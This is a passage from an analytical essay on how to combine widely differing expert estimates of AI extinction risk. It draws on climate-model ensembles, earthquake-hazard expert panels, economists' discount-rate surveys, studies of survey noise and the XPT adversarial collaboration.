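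Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, contrast two ways of reading an ensemble of climate models, both of which came out of a 2010 expert meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. On the truth-centred reading, each model's result is the truth plus that model's error. On the other, the truth is one more draw from the distribution that produced the models, so it is statistically indistinguishable from them. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) calls this reading "exchangeable" because it treats the Earth as if it were another climate model.

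The readings differ on how much an analyst gains by adding models. Let σ be the standard deviation of the models' results. If *n* models scatter independently around the truth, their mean typically misses it by σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the truth is another draw from the same distribution as the models, their mean approaches the centre of that distribution, but the truth can still lie anywhere in it. The typical miss is then σ√(1 + 1/n), which never falls below σ. The table gives the typical miss when σ is 1 °C.

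| Number of models | Truth-centred | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 °C | 1.12 °C |
| 23 | 0.21 °C | 1.02 °C |
| 100 | 0.10 °C | 1.00 °C |

Analysts can test the two readings on measured quantities, such as past temperatures. If each of the 23 models is independently as likely to be too high as too low, they will all be too high or all be too low only about once in four million cases. If the truth is another draw from the same distribution as the models, it is equally likely to take any of the 24 places in the ranking, so it should fall outside the models' range about one time in 12.

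The two readings also imply different correlations between the models' errors. The correlation is zero on the truth-centred reading. On the exchangeable reading it is 0.5 for any two models, because if the real climate is unusually warm, all the models look too cold together. By the formula for correlated errors in the previous section, any number of such models can give no more information than two independent ones.

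The truth-centred reading failed these tests. In the ensemble studied most closely, the models' errors were correlated, and adding models did not make their mean converge on the observations. The climate scientist James Annan, in the blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), called the reading "theoretically implausible and observationally refuted". By then, researchers had spent years trying to repair it with extra terms for bias.

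The exchangeable reading has problems too. Jebeile and Crucifix describe the common criticism that these are "ensembles of opportunity", made up of whatever models the research centres chose to submit. Each centre submits its best guess, so extreme but possible outcomes are underrepresented. Centres also share code and assumptions. If all the models omit the same process, reality may fall outside their range far more often than one time in 12. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) found little agreement even on how to approach independence. Many analysts take one simulation from each centre, but the boundary between one centre's work and another's is unclear. Anyone trying to count each circle of AI forecasters only once would have the same difficulty.

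For AI risk, the truth-centred reading is the noise model, which supports the log-odds pool for a large group. The exchangeable reading treats the log-odds that the evidence supports as one more draw from the distribution of forecasters' opinions, so the probability to act on is the average over that distribution, which is the arithmetic pool. For a large group whose estimates are spread like those of the five forecasters in the first section, the truth-centred reading gives 3.8% and the exchangeable reading gives 30%. Toby Ord's picture of the true probability as one of the reported numbers, picked at random, is essentially the exchangeable reading.

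### Stating the model before weighing the evidence

Climate scientists also disagree about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb draw lessons from a large 2020 assessment that they helped write. They want the organisers of future assessments to say at the start which model they will use to interpret the evidence.

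One of their examples is how much colder the world was at the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. They list 33 estimates, from 2.7 °C to 7.2 °C. If they assume that every study measures the same quantity and would get the same answer with perfect data, the cooling is 90% likely to lie between 4.5 °C and 4.8 °C. If they allow the studies to differ systematically because of their methods, the same estimates give a 90% range of 4.8 °C to 5.9 °C.

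The first range is so narrow and mild partly because one study reports 3.58 °C with a standard deviation of only 0.12 °C. If analysts weight by precision, that study gets almost half the total weight among the ten estimates with a stated error. The second method limits that study's influence because, once studies can differ systematically, a small stated error no longer shows that a study is close to the truth.

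Marvel and Webb call a related difficulty the "Twin Peaks" problem. Suppose one line of evidence gives an estimate of 2 ± 0.5 for a quantity, and another gives 5 ± 0.5. Multiplying the two distributions, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence about the same thing, gives 3.5 ± 0.35. This combined estimate is more precise than either original, but both originals almost rule it out. A sensible analyst would suspect that the two sources measure different things. Pooling an AI sceptic's 0.1% and a worried forecaster's 50% in log-odds creates the same problem, because it gives 3.1%, which neither would accept.

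Two lines of evidence about climate sensitivity, the ice age and the warming of the past century or so, fit together better if sensitivity depends on how warm the climate already is. Marvel and Webb compared a model that includes this effect with one that doesn't. With one reading of the ice-age evidence, the likelihood ratio was 1.33 in favour of including it. With another, it was 0.93, slightly against. Someone who began with even odds would end up giving the model with the effect a 57% or 48% probability, so these two large bodies of physical evidence hardly help to choose between the models.

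They recommend that organisers agree on one interpretive model if they can. Otherwise, organisers should list the candidate models, give each a starting probability, and take an average weighted by how well each fits the evidence. This is the mixture from the case for rival hypotheses, with weights that depend on the data.

Marvel and Webb treat stubborn experts the same way. In one example, an expert is almost certain of a value that implies a sensitivity of about 1.3 °C, and the evidence leaves that belief nearly unchanged. A second expert starts with an open mind. They give both experts equal weight at first, then adjust the weights by how well each expert's starting belief predicted the evidence. The combined result is almost identical to the second expert's view. This method can't reduce the weight given to a stubborn AI forecaster, whether at 0.01% or 99.99%, until evidence arrives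 that the rival views predict differently.

### Earthquake hazard and the fifth expert

Designers of nuclear plants need to know how often the ground will shake harder than a given level. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated this for sites in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the nuclear regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, covered most of them too. Large earthquakes are rare in that region, so both studies relied heavily on experts, some of whom took part in both.

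The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer. A National Research Council review attributes much of the larger gap between the means to the highest estimates, which pull up an arithmetic average. Livermore's estimates also had a much wider spread.

Livermore used five experts on ground motion, and the fifth affected the results so much that analysts began reporting them both with and without that expert. To see how this can happen, take an invented example in which four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The median is one in 100,000 and the geometric mean is about one in 40,000, but the arithmetic mean is about one in 4,800, and 96% of that comes from the fifth expert.

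Officials had to decide whether plants were safe enough, and two respectable studies gave them very different means. One group that set standards for government nuclear sites refused to use either mean and built a substitute from the medians and upper percentiles. The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry's institute then sponsored a committee to draw up better procedures. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that such studies differed mainly because analysts had consulted the experts and combined their answers differently, and much less because of the earth science.

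The committee's most useful idea for AI risk is that the same expert can answer as either a proponent or an evaluator. A proponent argues for one model, while an evaluator considers every model with some support and says how credible each is. The committee also asks experts to estimate what the wider scientific community would believe if everyone in it had seen the same data and heard the same arguments.

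This distinction can change a result even when both calculations use an arithmetic average. In the invented example, the equal average gives the fifth expert's model a weight of 20% only because one of the five experts favours it. Suppose instead that all five act as evaluators, and each gives that model a weight of 2%. The weights then come from judgements about the models rather than from which experts were included, and the mean hazard falls to about one in 34,000, a seventh of the earlier figure.

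The committee had some evidence that experts can do this. At its workshops on ground motion, experts disagreed about which model they would use if they could have only one, but when asked to spread weights over all the models, they gave remarkably similar answers. A survey that asked each expert only for the answer from a favourite model would have greatly overstated their disagreement.

Budnitz and colleagues favored equal weights where possible, once the experts had debated face to face and acted as evaluators. But they let the leader of a study use unequal weights when equal ones would misrepresent the scientific community. The sponsors wrote that sticking rigidly to equal weights could let a single outlier drive the result.

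Keith's objection applies here too. A procedure that represents the informed community's opinion gets the hazard right only if that opinion is sound, and a lone expert with an alarming model is occasionally right. The committee treated experts as outliers when their unusual interpretations had little support in logic or data. Applying that test to AI risk would be contentious, because the two sides disagree about what counts as support.

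According to the National Research Council, further work at Livermore traced the gap between the two earthquake studies to the way they had elicited the experts' inputs. Once researchers allowed for that, the difference in the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. Budnitz and colleagues wrote that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. Either way, much of what had looked like a scientific dispute came from procedure. A similar narrowing looks less likely for AI, since months of debate in the XPT left its two groups far apart. But the XPT's organisers did not have participants weight a common list of models.

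Such procedures are expensive. Later guidance from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the last. In the committee's original scheme, only top-level studies involve formally questioning a panel of evaluators.

### What 2,160 economists meant by a discount rate

Economists use a discount rate to compare costs and benefits at different dates. At a rate *r*, £1 due in *H* years is worth £e^(−Hr) today, and e^(−Hr) is called the discount factor. At a rate of 1%, £1 due in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today as it is at 5%.

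In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman published a survey that had asked economists what real interest rate to use for projects against climate change. The 2,160 answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4%. Weitzman converted each answer to a discount factor, averaged the factors, and converted the result back to a rate:

e^(−H × R(H)) = (e^(−Hr₁) + … + e^(−Hrₙ)) / n

Here *R*(*H*) is the rate to use for a payment *H* years away. The alternative is to average the rates themselves, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the discount factors. So this choice closely resembles the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds.

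If one economist says 1% and another says 7%, their average rate is 4%. Over 100 years, their discount factors are 0.368 and 0.0009. The average factor is 0.184, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. The 7% answer adds almost nothing to the average factor, because at that rate the distant future is worth almost nothing. The longer the horizon, the closer Weitzman's rate comes to the lowest answer in the survey.

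Freeman and Groom (2014) argue in *Positively gamma discounting* that this method suits only one reading of the survey. If respondents were expressing ethical views about what people owe to future generations, asking more economists would measure their disagreement better but wouldn't reduce it, and Weitzman's average is defensible. If respondents were forecasting future interest rates, they were all estimating one number that time will reveal, and more forecasts reduce the uncertainty about it. Weitzman's question allowed both readings because it mentioned both an interest rate and climate change. It also invited a "gut feeling".

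For forecasts with independent errors of variance σ², Freeman and Groom derive

R(H) = average answer − σ²H / 2n

The correction shrinks as *n* grows, so with thousands of independent forecasters the rate stays near 4% at every horizon. But economists' errors are correlated, so Freeman and Groom replace *n* with an effective number of independent experts. The survey had no question about how respondents reached their answers, so Freeman and Groom had to try values from 1,000 down to 12.

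The curve that Freeman and Groom fitted to the answers has a mean of 4.03% and a standard deviation of 2.5%. For a benefit of £1 million in 100 years, the correction with 12 effective experts is about 0.27 percentage points.

| Reading of the survey | Rate for 100 years | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible ethical differences | 2.4% | £90,000 |
| Forecasts worth 12 independent ones | 3.8% | £23,000 |
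| 2,160 independent forecasts | 4.0% | £18,000 |

The same benefit is worth about four times as much on the ethical reading as on the forecasting one. Freeman and Groom find that by 400 years the discount rate falls to 32% of its short-term level on the ethical reading, but only to 72% on the forecasting reading with 12 effective experts. The estimated damage from emitting a ton of carbon is $15.93 on the ethical reading and $5.35 on the forecasting one. The choice matters to governments because Weitzman's survey strongly influenced official policies that use lower rates for the distant future.

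The assumption about correlation mattered much less than the choice between the readings. Even when Freeman and Groom treated the 2,160 economists as only 12 independent ones, the forecasting results were within 10% of those from a flat 4% rate in every case they tried. For AI risk, the effective number of independent estimates matters more, because the estimates are further apart.

Weitzman's average is as sensitive to extreme answers as the pools of AI risk estimates are. Freeman and Groom fitted their curve only to the answers above zero, which leaves out the lowest ones. A single answer of −3% would give a discount factor of about 163,000 over 400 years. Including it among 2,160 answers would make the average factor at least 75, so £1 in 400 years would be worth more than £75 today. The long-run rate would fall from 1.3% to about −1.1%.

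Even on the ethical reading, Weitzman's formula is only one way to combine the answers. Freeman and Groom note that majority voting would select the median answer. They also point out that ethical answers usually contain some forecasts, for example of economic growth. Analysts could separate these out and pool them as forecasts, which would make the discount rate fall more slowly.

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2015) later surveyed 197 experts on these components of the long-term discount rate. In the published version, they report that the experts disagreed about procedures and exact values, but more than three-quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable. The experts' point estimates had therefore overstated their disagreement.

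### What carries over to AI risk

Disagreement about AI risk doesn't quite fit either of Freeman and Groom's readings. People who hold different world models disagree about facts, so unlike people with different ethics, some of them will turn out to be wrong. But asking more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty the way more forecasts of an interest rate do, because most new respondents join one of the existing sides. The exchangeable reading of climate models fits better because it concerns a factual question on which more opinions soon stop helping.

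That reading won acceptance because researchers could compare climate models with a measured past. Economists can follow bond yields, and seismologists have earthquake records, though these included too few large earthquakes in the eastern states to settle their disputes. Nobody can observe the true probability of extinction from AI and see where it ranks among the forecasters' estimates, as climate scientists do with observed temperatures and their models. The choice between 3.8% and 30% therefore has to rest on indirect evidence about why forecasters differ. Some of that evidence can come from forecasts of events that are sooner and easier to measure.

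The better methods of consulting experts don't depend on such data, and AI surveys could adopt them now. A survey could describe a few world models, ask each respondent for the risk under each, and then ask how likely each model is to be right. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% under a reassuring model and 50% under an alarming one, and gives the alarming model a weight of 5%. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be 2.6%, nearly all of it from the alarming model. If a worried respondent gives the same two risks but a weight of 60%, they disagree only about how likely each model is to be right. An analyst could then report the camps separately, as Keith would advise, or pool the weights while keeping the models separate. The answers would also show whether AI forecasters, like the ground-motion experts, agree more about the weights than one would expect from the models they favour.

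## Evidence that the estimates are noisy

If AI risk estimates are mostly noise, the same person, or a similar group of people, should give different answers when the wording, scale or day changes, and answers should move closer together when people reconsider. Someone who reasons from a settled world model should give much the same answer however a survey asks the question.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

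Wording hugely affected the estimates in the public surveys that accompanied the XPT. titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In one survey, 912 college graduates gave estimates in percent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

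| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

Nothing about AI explains a 600,000-fold difference. titotal attributes it to anchoring, unsure people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see, even if it is irrelevant. The lightning example may have pulled answers down. But percentages can also act as an anchor, because most everyday percentages are between 1 and 100 and people rarely write one as small as 0.00001%. So it isn't clear that the low median is the distorted one.

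The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement expected most of the effect to come from the examples. Another expected the effect to persist without them, because people associate "1 in X" with lotteries and percentages with elections. The first reader suggested testing this by showing one group rare events in percent and another group common events as "1 in X".

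It is also unclear how far the effect extends to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by its size but thought it probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that the effect on them could still be large. If the new format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% would become about one in 260,000 and one in 330,000, and the eightfold gap between the groups would disappear.

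People may have no stable belief about such small probabilities for a survey to find. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a "Heisenberg effect" in forecasting: people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked about them. Even surveys that use percentages disagree. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites earlier work in which Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The XPT's college graduates said 2%, but they were a different population.

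A wording effect of this kind is mostly a shared error. It moves a whole group's answers up or down, so it can't directly explain why people who read the same question disagree, and averaging their answers won't remove it. But it does suggest that many members of the public make up a number on the spot, in which case small differences in what comes to mind could scatter their answers widely.

### AI researchers contradict themselves too

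*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers a better test of experts because the survey randomly assigned its extinction questions to respondents. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so answers to the question about human inability to control AI should be no higher than answers to the general question. But the median was 10% for the control question and 5% for the general one, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. The 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a mechanism seems to make the outcome feel more likely.

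Each respondent also divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines eventually surpass humans at every task. The mean for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%, well below the means of 14% to 19% on the extinction questions. It should have been higher, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction and the assumption should make such an outcome more likely. The medians were all 5% or 10%, so the inconsistency comes largely from the high answers, which seem to shrink when people have to fit every outcome into 100%.

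Answers to the survey's questions about timing varied even more. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not give them the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later. One possible explanation Grace and colleagues mention is that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science. The way the question was asked also had a large effect. Researchers who named a year for a 50% chance of the task milestone put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

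The group's answers were nevertheless very stable over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for the general extinction question stayed at 5%, the mean moved from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the standard deviation from 22 to 23 percentage points. These statistics would be just as stable if everyone drew a new answer at random from the same distribution each year, so they reveal little about whether individuals changed their answers. Researchers have to ask the same people twice to distinguish those whose answers fluctuate from those who consistently disagree with each other.

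### Asking the same people twice

Suppose a person's answer consists of a stable part plus a new error on each occasion. The correlation between two rounds of answers then equals the share of the variance that is stable. A correlation of 0.9 would mean that most of the spread comes from stable differences between people, and one of 0.2 would mean that most of it comes from the new errors. A stable answer can still be wrong, so this method detects only errors that change between rounds.

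Psychologists have long found such errors. According to *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), people who judge the same event twice give different probabilities even when they have learned nothing new, and their answers vary more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Estimates of small probabilities can still be noisy, because this variation is measured in percentage points and a small error near zero can be large in log-odds.

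Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, followed 1,147 people through a series of surveys. Participants forecast quantities such as the dollar–rouble exchange rate in two formats. In the first, they divided 100% among ranges of values. In the second, they named the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Participants answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped. The correlation between a person's accuracy scores in the two surveys was 0.26 for the first format and 0.58 for the second.

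So a person who did well at assigning probabilities was only slightly more likely to do well again. The figure doesn't measure how stable people's answers were, because swapping the formats meant comparing scores on different questions, and scores also depend on luck. But the same people looked much more consistent when they named values instead of probabilities, which suggests that the usual way of asking for probabilities adds noise. Extinction is a single yes-or-no event, so the only way to turn it into a question about values is to ask for its date.

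Kestin and Soares come closest to a repeat test for AI risk itself. They polled their Harvard audience before and after an event of about an hour, which included a 13-minute talk by Soares, a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and questions. The poll offered seven probability ranges. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose by one range, to 60–80%.

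Pure noise would move people up and down about equally, so most of these changes were probably a response to the event. It may have persuaded people, or they may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. If random error explains the six downward changes and an equal number of upward ones, it accounts for about 12 changes among 89 people. People who already knew the subject well changed their answers less often. Eight of the ten self-described experts kept their answer and the other two lowered it, whereas 60% of people with little prior knowledge raised theirs.

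This is only weak evidence that the estimates are stable, because people could remember what they had said an hour earlier and a range 20 points wide hides moderate changes. The lowest range, "under 5%", also covers everything from 4% to one in a trillion, which is where forecasters' log-odds differ most. The ranges may also have raised the answers, since anyone who took the middle of the scale for a normal answer would have chosen 40–60%. The median AI researcher in 2023 said 5%, which is the boundary between the lowest two of the seven options.

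*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side in the XPT. Noise explains the public's answers well, but it explains much less of the disagreement among people who have studied the question.

### What 241 language models agree on

Language models are easy to ask repeatedly. In November 2026 Kauk asked the 241 models from 33 developers five times at each setting. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, which is narrow in percentage points but a fivefold range in odds. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers.

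Even these answers are quite noisy. The correlation between single runs was 0.54, so almost half of the variance among single answers came from differences between runs. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85. Longer reasoning, the nearest equivalent to reconsidering, hardly changed the estimates, though the maximum setting raised the upper end of the models' 90% intervals by 2.7 points.

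The agreement shows that overlapping training texts and similar methods of training models to behave well produce similar answers, but it can't show that 10% is right. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and 10% lies between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%. Models that repeated an average of what people have written would agree just as closely whether the evidence supported a risk of one in a million or 60%.

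It also doesn't show that human experts would agree if they all read the same things. Developers adjust how models answer contested questions, and a moderate figure is a safe answer. Kauk found that estimates rise with a model's price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the bottom of the range to 13.2% at the top, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Newer models also agree more closely with each other. Both findings might mean that better models understand the risk better, but newer models may just have been trained on more of the same text, including published estimates. Kauk suggests withholding those estimates from training to see whether models still give the 10% figure.

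### How small errors become large ones

titotal lists eight causes of error in all. Several push everybody the same way. One is a misguided humility, which titotal illustrates with a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because a lower number would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his modesty makes him wrong by a factor of 700. Groupthink can also spread one prominent person's guess through a community. Errors like these bias a pool without adding to the spread.

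Multiplying steps adds to the noise. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the connections between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next.

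Many AI risk estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps. Suppose there are six steps and the correct probability for each is 50%, so the total is 1.6%. Someone who is too high by a factor of 1.5 at every step says 75% each time and gets 17.8%, while someone who is too low by the same factor says 33% and gets 0.14%. Their totals differ by a factor of about 130, although they don't seem far apart on any single step. If each person's errors were randomly high or low at each step, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in the total would be a factor of 2.7 instead of 11.

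This is evidence for rival world models as well as for noise. People whose errors all lean in one direction usually have an outlook thatRuns through their estimates, such as general confidence that institutions will cope. Multiplication therefore magnifies differences between world models at least as much as it magnifies carelessness.

titotal's point about unbounded scales fits noise better. Somebody guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is above ten thousand and below a few billion, so the guess can only be wrong by so much. A probability has no such floor. One of the commenters on the XPT suspected that many people share the opinion that AI extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely" and express it with wildly different numbers. Some of the eleven orders of magnitude among the superforecasters may be differences of expression like this.

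If so, the log-odds pool gives this noise far too much influence, because it moves a lot when one sceptic changes one tiny estimate to another. The pool suits noisy estimates only if errors are of similar size across the log-odds scale, and they are probably much larger for very low probabilities. An analyst who thinks the estimates are noisy should therefore give tiny ones less weight, or use the median.

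### The optimizer's curse, step by step

titotal's June 2026 simulation of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of top-ranked estimates to be too high, works out what follows if errors really are as large as the spread suggests.

The simulation starts by drawing the true risks of 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which large values are rare but not as rare as under a bell curve. Many measures of danger, such as deaths in wars and terrorist attacks, roughly follow one. With titotal's settings, the chance that a threat's true risk exceeds some value *x* is

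P(true risk > x) = 10⁻⁷ / x

for any *x* above the minimum of one in ten million. A tenth of the threats are therefore above one in a million, and a hundredth are above one in 100,000.

A researcher then estimates each risk, with an error that multiplies the truth:

estimate = true risk × 10^N

Here *N* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so about 68% of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. The simulation caps estimates at 100%. The researcher then picks the threat with the highest estimate. In one run, that threat had an estimated risk of 6.64% and a true risk of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

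Most of that number follows from simple arithmetic. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, this is an error of nearly five orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 80,000. The simulated result is slightly lower because the top threat doesn't always have the largest error.

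| Settings | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 100 threats, standard deviation of 2 (the default) | about 60,000 |
| 10 threats | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million |
| More varied true risks, standard deviation of 1.5 | over 100 |

The curse is also worse for threats that people understand poorly. titotal ran a version with 50 well-studied threats, whose errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and 50 speculative threats, whose errors had the usual standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but the well-studied threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Toby Ord's published estimates put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

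### Do the parameters produce the result?

The commenter dan.pandori, who blamed the result on the choice of numbers, objected that nearly all the true risks lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude, so the ranking can hardly reflect anything except error. Indeed, on a logarithmic scale, differences between the true risks make up under 5% of the variance in the estimates. In effect, titotal assumed that researchers know almost nothing about which threats are dangerous, and that assumption produces the large overestimate in the simulation.

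titotal replied with the settings in the table's last row, which raise the share to about 25% and still leave the top threat more than 100 times too high. That is a fair defence of the curse but not of the headline figure. Dividing a 10% estimate by 60,000 gives a negligible risk, while dividing it by 100 gives 0.1%, which many governments would take seriously.

The commenter Jack_S pointed out that the model also assumes that high true risks are practically impossible and that its researcher never learns from evidence. Under the default settings, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1% is about one in a thousand. titotal answers the first point in advance, saying that the minimum risk doesn't affect the size of the overestimate. That is arithmetically correct, but titotal chose the minimum so that the top estimates would resemble published ones. Errors this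 large can produce such estimates only if the true risks are tiny, so the argument depends on the size of the errors.

### Spread is not a measure of error

titotal took the standard deviation of 2 from the spread of experts' answers, and warned that the actual errors might be larger. They might also be smaller in the way that matters for a ranking. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A person who is too high on everything adds to the spread between people but doesn't push one threat above the others. If half of the variance in the errors were of this kind, the arithmetic above would give a factor of about 3,000 instead of 80,000.

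The simulation also describes one researcher working alone. If a hundred researchers made independent errors of the same size and averaged their log-odds, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 2 to 0.2, and the top threat would typically be at most three times too high. The curse remains severe only if the errors are shared, as they would be if an early overestimate of AI risk had spread through a community. But shared errors don't widen the spread of estimates. Although the language models' answers lie within a fivefold range of odds, this doesn't mean we know the risk of extinction from AI to within a factor of five.

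It is just as easy to mistake a disagreement between world models for noise. If a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried forecaster at 50% each reason carefully from a different world model, one of them may be nearly right and the other badly wrong. The standard deviation of their estimates does not measure either person's error. The steadiness of the better-informed respondents suggests that at least some forecasters do reason from different world models.

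## Evidence that the disagreement comes from different world models

If forecasters hold rival world models, debate should hardly change their AI risk estimates, because each side will judge new arguments by its existing assumptions. Their estimates should also correlate with their answers to other questions, such as how soon AI will surpass people and whether it will have goals of its own. If the estimates were mostly noise, that correlation would be weak. Under rival world models, a few identifiable assumptions should also explain the gap between two forecasters' estimates.

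### Months of debate in the XPT

Participants in the XPT worked in teams, and the organisers gave them an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but the debate changed few minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the superforecasters and experts often agreed about the near future. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. That difference is small compared with the eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction risk, so they seem to have disagreed less about the next few years of AI than about what would follow.

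Critics doubted that the debate was a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that team activity seemed to fall off as the tournament went on. If they are right, the estimates may have stayed the same because participants weren't paying enough attention.

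### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this objection in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

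Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's position. Between calls, they argued on an online forum.

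Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
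| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

Debate explains only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

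It is hard to blame the remaining gap on ignorance of the other side's arguments. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. This suggests they had at least paid attention to the arguments they rejected. Some still thought the other group misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach.

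The spread of the sceptics' estimates in the table is also a reason not to treat them as a single camp. At the start, their highest estimate was 30 million times their lowest, a spread in log-odds about three times the distance between the two groups' medians. By the end, the highest was 20,000 times the lowest, mostly because the lowest estimate had risen a thousandfold. Such large changes at tiny probabilities look more like noise than a change of world model.

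### Why no short-term question would close the gap

If the groups disagreed only about what AI will be like in a few years, they would agree about the risk once those years had passed. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They differ only about the chance of such growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so they will agree almost completely by 2030, when they know whether it has happened.

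The participants and organisers searched for real questions like this, which they called cruxes. They came up with about 250 ideas, collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened.

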